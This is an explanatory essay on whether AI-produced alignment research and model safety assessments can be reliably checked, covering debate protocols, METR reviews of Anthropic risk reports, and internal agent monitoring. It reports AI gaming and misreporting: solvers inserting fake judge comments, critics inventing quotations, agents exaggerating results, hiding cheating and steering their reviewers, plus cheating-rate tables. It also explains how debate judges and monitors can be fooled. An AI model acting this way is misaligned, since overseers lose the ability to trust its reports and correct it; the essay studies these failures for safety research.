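The risk is more than ninety times higher, but the difference would be hard to notice in a single study, because a scheming model would pass it 55% of the time instead of 50%.

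Ten more studies with the same assumption would leave the figure at about 9%, because they can't reduce the chance that the assumption is false. Testing the assumption would be far more useful. If testing reduced the chance that it is false from 10% to 1%, the probability of scheming would fall to about 1.1%. Or the company could base five of its ten studies on a different assumption. If each assumption had an independent 10% chance of being false, a scheming model would pass all ten with probability (0.1 + 0.9/32)², and the probability of scheming would be about 1.6%.

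To do any of this, the company has to know what its studies have in common. Some connections are obvious, such as two papers using the same technique to examine a model's internal workings, but others are not, and comparing studies two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose each of three studies misses a scheming model half the time, and any two of them both miss it a quarter of the time, as they would if they were independent. All three would miss it one time in eight if the three were fully independent, but with the same figures they could all miss it one time in four. This happens when there are four equally likely outcomes, one in which all three studies miss the model and three in which only one does, a different study each time.

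The connections can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. The company might try to simplify the problem by having an agent pick out the few most important papers, but it would then depend on the agent's judgement. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how pieces of evidence depend on one another. These should help with the connections people know about.

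### The asymmetry with capability research

Research on making AI more capable gets much better feedback than alignment research. Griffin points out in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that a good research idea may be hard to recognize, but it eventually improves performance on benchmarks. A company can try an idea and discard it if the scores don't rise. Companies can't use the same trial and error for alignment, because deploying a misaligned superintelligence would be catastrophic. Rewarding agents for alignment research that looks good to human evaluators is safer, but Griffin doubts it would be wise.

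Taken literally, the gate would let AI make models more capable but not judge whether they are safe. Suppose a company takes a year to develop a model and six months to assess it. If AI makes development five times faster while people keep assessing at their old speed, the next model will take about ten weeks to develop and still take six months to assess. Models awaiting assessment will pile up, and the company will be tempted to shorten the assessment, so a rule meant to prevent harm would make a careless release more likely.

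Griffin says only that the feedback on capability research is safe, and warns that automating the research may still produce a misaligned system. That suggests repairing the gate by applying it to what the research produces. A benchmark run endangers nobody, but the research leads to a more capable model, and any harm that model does should count against the research. If nobody can safely check the model, the company shouldn't release it, however easy it was to check each experiment. Under this rule, agents could still do a great deal of safety research, such as running experiments on small models, proposing methods and looking for flaws in an assessment, as long as the company didn't relax a safeguard just because an agent judged it safe to do so.

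If the repaired gate covered every contribution to more capable models, it would stop a lot of ordinary engineering, such as work on faster chips and better compilers. Applying the gate to a few decisions, such as whether to start using a new model inside the company, would be more workable. But that rule, much like Cohen's proposed ban, would cover models rather than tasks, and it should apply equally to models that people built without help from AI.

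The repaired gate would also stop development once nobody could produce a reliable assessment. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the halt would last and what people would lose in the meantime. Griffin's concern is whether people solve alignment for a given level of capability before models reach it. If capability research keeps getting better feedback than alignment research, they might not solve it in time, even if a solution exists.

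### Whether people can do the task any better

A human researcher can't release a dangerous model and see what happens either. If the gate counts only the harm that AI adds, we should compare the assessments people make alone with those they make using AI. Suppose people alone would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous models, and people with AI only 3%. Keeping AI out of the assessment would then make disaster more likely. This is a strong objection to a gate that restricts only the AI, but a company still wouldn't know which assessment to trust, because nobody can measure either error rate without releasing dangerous models.

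Carlsmith gives human work more trust in one respect, because researchers often have good evidence that they and their colleagues are trying to do good research rather than please a reviewer. Such evidence is harder to get about an AI. Still, the human record isn't especially reassuring, since alignment researchers disagree about which existing work in their field is good.

People are also slow, and few of them have the necessary skills. Carlsmith warns that if AI greatly speeds up capability research while safety research still depends on human labour, people probably won't have enough time unless companies hold back. He therefore wants companies to try very hard to automate alignment research, and thinks they have "a real shot" at doing it safely. People could still evaluate the results while the agents kept working, and step in only when they found a problem.

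Both points seem right, and together they weaken the case for a rule that requires only that people make the assessment. Such a rule could improve safety if development also slowed to the pace of human assessment. Otherwise, assessors would have less and less time for each model, and any advantage in their judgement could easily disappear.

### How much alignment research is ordinary science

Carlsmith also argues that alignment research varies in how hard it is to evaluate. In some research, success means making a number go up. A lot of alignment research looks to him like normal science, such as an experiment on whether a model trained on easy questions stays honest on harder ones. People have a good record of evaluating normal science, even though it takes more judgement than reading a score. He is more worried about conceptual research, such as an argument about what evidence from today's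 models can reveal about a superintelligent one. Often the main way to evaluate a claim in that kind of research is for people to think about it.

Carlsmith's plan is to automate the empirical research first and use it to make the conceptual research easier to evaluate. Agents could run a huge number of experiments on how training generalises, how to read a model's internal workings and how to detect scheming. He also takes some comfort in other kinds of research being hard to evaluate too. This may slow the automation of capability research, and it gives companies a commercial reason to find better ways to evaluate research. But he acknowledges that mistakes in other fields may matter less, and that the solutions could come too late if AI research is moving very fast by then. Alignment is also a young field, with few experts and few examples of good work for an AI to learn from.

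John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, which Griffin recommends, describes the main difficulty with this plan. An early AI produces alignment research that looks good, but nobody can safely verify it, because testing it would mean building a superintelligence. Normal science has a good record largely because its experiments can expose false theories. A chemist's false theory sooner or later leads to a failed reaction, but an alignment researcher's might hold up through years of experiments on weak models and first fail on a model that is too strong to correct.

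Bowkis and colleagues similarly argue that researchers can reliably test their solutions only on models that are weaker than humans. Misalignment in these models is often easy to catch, because the models write down their intentions or deceive people in obvious ways. So even if the experiments are ordinary science, researchers have to go beyond ordinary science to apply the results to a much stronger model.

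Carlsmith's plan is most convincing if models improve gradually. A company could then check its judgement by predicting how well each safety method will work on the next model before testing it. Correct predictions for ten models in a row would be decent evidence about an eleventh that was only slightly stronger, but much weaker evidence about the first model that could hide its intentions from every test. Much alignment research can therefore pass the evaluability gate, but the final judgement about whether a very capable model is safe still can't.

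### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic already publishes assessments of this kind. Its 186-page August 2026 risk report covers February to July. According to a security blog's guide to the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

Part of the argument combines evidence in the way that worries Bowkis and colleagues. Anthropic claims that its models are "very unlikely" to have a severe form of misalignment that is pervasive and unnoticed. It supports this with four weaker claims. Its experience with earlier models and its alignment tests each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its analysis of how it trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

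The combined claim is stronger than any of the four that support it. That is reasonable if the four are independent enough, but they probably overlap. Anthropic presumably judged its earlier models partly with similar tests, so a weakness in those tests would undermine two of the four claims. The report acknowledges that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would make experience with earlier models less relevant. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, so an AI is already helping to judge models from its own family.

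METR reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

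Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication. It made no redactions, and METR says the company's comments didn't change any of the review's conclusions. The review came out about three months after the date the judgement applied to, so it couldn't have served as a gate on those models.

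In effect, METR accepted the assessment because the models probably couldn't have caused a catastrophe even if they were misaligned. METR's later work suggests that this may soon change. In November, METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data and again agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating research. The security blog's guide adds that models now do so well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability that the tests can no longer measure the limits of that ability.

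Once a model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the assessment has to rest on evidence about what it would choose to do, and METR found that evidence inadequate. METR (2026) had raised a similar concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed with the company mainly over evaluation awareness, which it thought might weaken the alignment test results.

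Better tests alone may not show whether the next model is safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish their models' scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Companies also don't usually make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks that plans for outside auditors are ahead of the science, and argues that companies should make their evidence about risk transparent.

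METR's October review gives a concrete reason to agree. METR had access to examples that Anthropic left out of the public report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outside researchers with only the public version could not have discovered this, and might have relied on the monitoring too much.

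## Debate and other methods for making more work checkable

Access to more evidence, which METR had, doesn't help reviewers who can't tell whether the reasoning based on it is sound. Scalable oversight is meant to help these reviewers. If it works, some tasks that nobody can judge well today could pass the gate.

The best-studied method is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who couldn't have answered it alone decides which one won. Developers can also reward the winner, hoping to train AI systems to give answers that survive criticism.

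### How a debate narrows to one point

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method with a large change to a company's software. One AI, the author, has written the change and says it works. The other, the reviewer, claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The author defends the function by tracing what it does with that input, step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying the library doesn't behave as the author claims. The author cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company's live system runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version is running without reading the rest of the change.

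That one fact can settle the dispute because both sides have made their arguments depend on it. If the versions differ, the author's support for that step fails, and so does the defence of the function and of the whole change. If they match, the reviewer's objection fails.

The judge learns more when the reviewer wins than when the author does. A bug that the reviewer demonstrates is real, whoever found it. But if the objection fails, the judge learns only that this reviewer had nothing better to offer, which is reassuring only if the reviewer is skilled and was trying to win.

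Narrowing a dispute to a single step saves a lot of work. If an argument has a million steps, the author claims that both halves are correct, the reviewer chooses the half that contains the alleged mistake, and they repeat this with that half. After 20 rounds only one step is left to check, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that in an idealised debate, a judge who can solve only problems that take a reasonable amount of time could settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computer takes. Their proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

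A debate also has to end at something a person can check. If two AI systems had debated in 2006 whether TGN1412 was safe to give to people, they might have narrowed the question to whether human immune cells would react as the monkeys' had, but no judge could have looked up the answer. The debate could still have been useful, since a judge who saw it end there might have insisted on a longer wait between volunteers. But it couldn't have replaced the missing evidence, so a task that fails the gate because the decisive trial is dangerous will usually still fail after a debate.

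### Flaws that nobody can locate

A dishonest author can exploit the narrowing by splitting an easy question into hard ones. Suppose the author claims that 8,051 is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. The reviewer points to the range that contains 83 and wins. Now suppose the number is the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. Both AI systems can quickly test that the number isn't prime, but they have no practical way to find its factors. The reviewer knows that one of the ten ranges must contain a factor but can only guess which, and has to guess again each time the author splits a range further, so the author will almost certainly win with a false claim.

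Researchers call this the obfuscated-arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. A 2024 proposal avoids it by requiring the author to write out the complete argument in advance. For the software change, documenting how and why every piece of code works would remove most of the benefit of narrowing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change the reviewer's task. In prover-estimator debate, the prover splits a claim into subclaims, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the prover earns a reward only if it is right about the direction of the error, with a larger reward for a larger error. In the last round, the protocol compares the estimator's probability with a person's judgement.

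In the example of the huge number, the estimator no longer has to find the factor and can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing it. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will probably choose a range without it, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover splits that range into ten and again has to guess, the estimate will be off by about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

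An honest prover can win only under two assumptions. The AI has to be able to answer every subclaim it uses, and the argument has to be stable, which means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

P(conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

where ρ should be small. Suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies support it. Overturning two of the eight would remove the majority. If someone picked those two at random, each of the eight would have a one in four chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would certainly fail, so ρ is 4. But if an argument has 100 steps and all of them must hold, a 1% chance of error in each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly wrong. For that argument ρ is 100.

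The method therefore suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence better than those that rest on long chains of reasoning. This matters less in mathematics, because Lean can check every step. The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct, but for a gate this is a better error than accepting incorrect ones.

The guarantee has other limits. The estimator's work grows by a factor of eight with each added subclaim, so going from two subclaims to ten multiplies it by more than 16 million. The prover therefore has to split each claim into only a few parts. The protection against a dishonest prover also holds only on average over many questions, so it offers little assurance to someone who needs the right answer to one question with irreversible consequences. In the July 2026 revision, three new co-authors fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

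*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) raises the more basic objection that theoretical work on debate has largely left open whether training would lead a model to learn the right answers. A game in which honesty is the best strategy helps only if the models learn that strategy.

### Experiments with human judges

In reading comprehension experiments in 2022, short debates didn't make judges significantly better at answering questions about a long text that they couldn't read in full. In 2023 and 2024, researchers let debaters quote from a text hidden from the judge, and judges did better than under "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong and the judge can question it. When judges could see all the material, they didn't consistently do better with debate than when answering alone. Some of the gains with hidden texts probably came from debaters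 finding useful quotations rather than from judges reasoning better.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary chatbot use. Someone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer usually hears from one model and no opponent.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the largest of the new studies on this question. Carro, Mester and colleagues recruited 507 people to judge claims about scientific and technical developments that few non-experts know well, such as "mirror life". About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words.

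After reading a debate, judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that chance could easily explain. Debate helped, but guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. In a larger pool that included judges who went on to discuss the debate in groups, those who were at least 85% confident were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the pool. A company that acted only on confident verdicts would still be wrong about a quarter of the time and would need another way to decide most cases.

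Debaters can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had AI systems debate who committed the crime in four detective stories. In most of the debates, they rewrote one side's speeches to use a rhetorical trick, such as jargon, padding or a logical fallacy, without changing the facts of the case. Among 369 judges, the tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. Only 30% of judges identified which side had used a trick.

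Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the order never changed within a story, so the two stories in which that side spoke first may have been easier. The 8.6-point effect of the tricks is more reliable, because each story appeared in versions with the tricks on either side. It may still overstate what an ordinary debater would achieve, since the researchers kept only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge.

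Simply telling judges to look for physical evidence might make them more accurate. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may just have been better judges, but researchers could easily test whether the instruction helps.

### Experiments with AI judges

People are too slow to judge every answer during training, so developers would like weaker AI models to do it. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90% but had no significant effect on most of the other judges. It lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a small model, from 72% to 48%. Larger panels of AI judges did no better than small ones. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, those in a correct minority gave in to the majority more often than those in an incorrect minority. They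 gave in less often when the panel used a mixture of models.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees grows. They gave models Elo scores, as in chess, where a 400-point lead means winning about 10 games in 11. They tested the models in four games: debate, finding a hidden killer among villagers, finding backdoors in code, and stopping a role-played escape by an AI. In debate, more capable models were better judges but hardly any better at winning, which is desirable in an oversight method.

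From these results, they calculated the chance that oversight succeeds at every step when a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next, and so on across a gap of 400 points in general ability. The chance was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for the other three games. The calculation assumes that the debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

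In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for the mixed results. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles, with a critic that could agree or disagree with a proposed answer. Debate clearly helped in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Nearly all the benefit came from a single critique, not the later rebuttals. The explanation is promising, but five pairs are too few to establish it as a rule.

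In the pairs where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the judge approves 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones. The judge then approves 720 right answers and 60 wrong ones, so 7.7% of the approved answers are wrong. If a critic lowers the 30% to 20%, the judge approves 40 wrong answers, which is 5.3% of the approved answers. This improvement is worthwhile, but it wouldn't make an uncheckable task checkable.

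Debate may be more valuable during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker, fixed Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned to fool the judge by inserting fake comments attributed to the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

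When the researchers also trained the model to act as a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the 2 extra percentage points, because developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

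The critics weren't especially honest, however. In early runs they won almost every debate by writing at great length, so the researchers limited them to 50 to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is the default outcome unless developers restrict the debaters. When the researchers weakened the judge further, critics invented quotations from the solver's work. In another experiment, the researchers used the correct answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, and it improved only slowly. This counts against the idea that truth has a natural advantage in debate, although the judge's verdicts may have changed too rarely or inconsistently for the critic to learn from them.

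### Why known answers limit the results

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because measuring how often the judges were right requires knowing the answers. Weak-to-strong experiments have the same limit. But people can check answers to such questions without a debate. Using debate on a task that nobody can otherwise check means assuming that its success rate on questions with known answers carries over.

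This assumption is fairly reasonable when a non-expert judges work that experts understand, as in Carro and colleagues' study. It is much weaker for fuzzy tasks. In mathematics, a critic can point to a faulty line and the judge can redo the calculation. There may be no such line to point to when two AI systems disagree about whether an experiment on small models is evidence about much larger ones. Kenton and colleagues warn that in subjective areas an AI judge may find it substantially harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

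A debate about a fuzzy task is partly a process check, because the reason to trust the verdict is the method's record on easier questions. It may look like only an output check because the judge hears arguments about the work itself.

### When the AI argues better than any human

A judge also has to resist systems that may be extremely persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The humans included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the policy issues and prepared in advance. The AI still moved people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than these debaters did. In a separate experiment, it was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

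The AI's main advantage was volume. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human writing speed and length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell true claims from false ones, since the share of false claims was almost unrelated to their sense that the other side had lied.

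This doesn't show that debate fails, because the study had one persuader at a time and used policy questions without an agreed answer, whereas in a debate the judge also hears an equally persuasive opponent. The result is more worrying for consultancy, and so for the ordinary case of a manager reading an AI's argument for its own work. The findings also support strict word limits, like those Kenton and colleagues used, although a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

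After five to ten months, the AI's average effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is reassuring about public opinion, but less so about a judge who approves a new model the same day the AI persuades them.

### Splitting work into parts that people can check

Developers can also avoid persuasion by giving people smaller things to judge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes splitting a task until each part can be verified. The company delegating the task doesn't have to trust the agent that does an easily verified part, such as a mathematical proof. Parts that are hard to verify, such as open-ended research, need either an agent that the company has strong reasons to trust or expensive human oversight. The paper treats reversibility as a separate property. For example, drafting an email is easy to undo, but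 sending it isn't.

Suppose a company wants AI agents to move its payroll to a new system. One agent exports the staff records, another calculates each person's pay, and a third prepares the bank transfers. Staff can compare the results with last month's payroll before a person approves the transfers. The company couldn't safely let an agent do the whole job unchecked, but it can let agents do most of the work because sending the money, which is irreversible, is a separate step.

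Parts that are each correct can still give a wrong result when combined. If the export lists monthly salaries and the next agent treats them as annual, the export will match the old system and the calculation will be right for the figures it received, but everybody will be paid a twelfth of what they are owed. So somebody has to check how the parts fit together. Small risks also add up across the parts, as they do over a series of models. With 100 parts and an independent 1% chance of a missed error in each, the chance of at least one missed error is about 63%.

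Comparing the final payroll with last month's would catch the salary mistake. Some work has no such final comparison. In a safety assessment, for example, checking each study separately would miss a false assumption that all the studies share. Deciding how to split up such work is itself hard to supervise.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

If people can't split a task into checkable parts, they can train an AI on similar tasks that they can grade and hope that it behaves as well on the rest. Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, proposes doing this for research. Graders would score how well agents respond to evidence and identify important uncertainties, not whether they reach the grader's preferred conclusion. To reduce bias, the questions would cover topics on which graders have few opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university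 enrolment. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways, then ask the group harder questions, such as whether to release a model.

Clymer also suggests a safe way to test the agents. Developers could leave everything written after 2020 out of the training data, then see whether the agents predict later events better than people can and rediscover important results. This is a much better test than asking whether their research looks convincing, because graders can check the agents' answers against what happened.

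The plan depends on the agents not being badly misaligned to begin with. An agent that only seeks approval would also do well on questions that people can grade, and might then tell them what they want to hear on questions they can't. Clymer accepts this and says developers would still need research good enough to rule out this kind of misalignment. Agents that make an honest effort should be at least as good as the people they replace.

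Commenters on the post object that agents trained to look aligned will look aligned whatever their goals are. One adds that an agent may be able to tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate, and that hiding the difference might mean withholding so much knowledge that the agent becomes far less useful. They also point out that the worry was always about subtly wrong AI research rather than obviously bad research, since subtly wrong work can take longer to check than doing the job from scratch.

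Carlsmith describes a more general version of the plan in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* and calls it "epistemic bootstrapping". People start with work and processes they already have good reason to trust, use those to check slightly harder work, and extend their trust one step at a time. Human knowledge already grows this way, since few patients check their doctor's training themselves and many rely instead on the bodies that license doctors. The order matters because a company that trusts an AI too early may then use it to approve other systems. Each new check also has to be independent of what it checks.

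### When an approval should count

A company may claim that an AI should be allowed to do a task because an oversight method will approve only good work. This claim should be accepted only if the company can show how often the method approves bad work. The company could collect problems with known answers, have a capable AI try to get wrong answers approved, and count how often the AI succeeds. By the 3/n rule, the method would have to reject about 3,000 wrong answers in a row for the company to show with 95% confidence that it approves fewer than 1 in 1,000.

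The examples also have to resemble the real work. For research, the company could use projects that finished too recently for the AI to have learned the results. It should run the test after training, with questions and judges not used in training, because Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to fool the judge that rewarded it. Before a company relies on debate, Elasky and colleagues suggest also checking whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The company would have to repeat these checks whenever it changed one of the models.

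Even a good score would need an argument that it applies to the task. *Automation collapse*, a post about automating safety research, points out that nobody yet has a well-developed argument that people can recognise when such research is correct. It also suggests that such an argument, if found, might support a simpler arrangement in which people define more of the structure themselves.

A change to a billing program could plausibly meet this standard. The company can plant thousands of bugs, measure how many get past the debate, and restore the old version if customers receive wrong bills. A judgement that a very capable new model is safe can't meet it at present, because nobody has a set of such models already known to be safe or dangerous to test the method on. A debate about the model would still be worth holding, since the critic might demonstrate a flaw that justifies stopping the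 release. But if the critic found nothing, the company couldn't tell whether the model was safe or the critic had missed something.

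## AI research inside companies and the pressure to delegate unchecked work

AI companies already delegate much of their research to their own models without first showing that people can reliably check the results. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published estimates of how much they delegate.

### How much research the agents do

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October, the agents finished an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assign. If researchers learned to assign only tasks the agents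 do well, the rate would rise even if the agents had not improved.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. But a higher success rate doesn't make a task safer to delegate. Engineers can often see that serving code is broken by running it, whereas if an agent misses a problem in a training run, nobody gets an alert, just as if the run were fine.

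Anthropic rates its own work from 0 to 5 by how independently AI does it. At level 4, an AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise, and at level 5 it works entirely alone. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the results as a way for the public to track progress. Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the measured work entirely alone.

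凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains how Anthropic got the 26% figure. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how much of it was automated. A model from the same family may overrate the automation, but even if the true share were half as large, it would still have grown from under 1% to 13% in six months.

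The same report gives a rare look at how much of this work people see. In August, a monitor checked over a billion agent decisions before they took effect and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and roughly 50 with the highest priority go to a person. This may work well if the ranking is good, but staff would rarely find out if the system had ranked a serious case too low, because they see only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

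METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR wouldn't be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

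The estimate depends a good deal on the method. An index of benchmark scores has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models gives 1.4. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is less informative about research that is hard to check. Outsiders can't settle the matter themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

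### Overselling and undisclosed cheating

Benchmarks with clear answers also can't show how agents behave when their work is hard to check. In April 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, described how they had behaved on such work for him in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone for long periods on very difficult tasks. They often exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. On the hardest tasks they quite commonly cheated without making this clear.

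For example, he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce the results of a published paper and test some further ideas. It often skipped substantial parts of the project without mentioning this in its report. When he asked such an agent directly whether it had followed all the instructions, it usually admitted at once that it hadn't.

Having a second copy of the model review the work helped, but not enough. Agents that launched their own reviewers sometimes gave them instructions that led to gentler reviews. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that the agent had succeeded when it hadn't, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Runs in which the agent cheated could also look better than honest runs while achieving less.

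Greenblatt suspects that developers rewarded these models in training for work that looked successful, on tasks where the graders couldn't tell whether it was. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar prediction about agents trained on people's approval. Greenblatt doesn't think the models were secretly pursuing a goal of their own. He also acknowledges that his use was unusual and that someone working closely with a model on ordinary programming would see far fewer problems.

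An Anthropic researcher who replied to the post agreed with much of it but thought it needed more emphasis on what had gone right. The researcher said that current models don't scheme or strategically sabotage their training, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they usually admit mistakes but was less sure that they never deliberately hide them.

The two positions are mostly compatible. An agent that confesses when asked is much less dangerous than one that would lie, and a company can ask at the end of every task. But this helps only if someone thinks to ask about the right thing. Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz, who wrote a paper with Claude's help, found that Claude had dropped part of an error estimate and smoothed a curve to make a plot look better. When he had asked it to look for further mistakes, it had found none.

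### Inability and misleading conduct

Suppose a company asks an agent to run ten experiments and it completes seven. If the agent reports which seven it completed, the company knows which three to run again. If it claims to have completed all ten, somebody has to check all ten to find the missing three. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but only the honest report reduces the amount of checking.

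Two sets of tests from late 2026 measure these qualities separately. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and staff graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempts, and they struggled to identify the most important findings. Two Claude models, though, analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would.

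The security startup Gray Swan instead counted how often agents cheated, across 25 scenarios. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), Astra did best and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did worst.

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Fable did better work than Astra in Epoch's tests but cheated about five times as often in Gray Swan's. A company might reasonably prefer Fable for work it can check thoroughly and Astra for work it can check less thoroughly. But the two sets of tests used different tasks, so neither result shows how often a model would mislead Epoch's staff.

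Epoch also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people, which doesn't fit neatly into either category. This may be honest bad judgement, but it would make the models poor reviewers of work by other copies of themselves, which is how many companies would like to use them.

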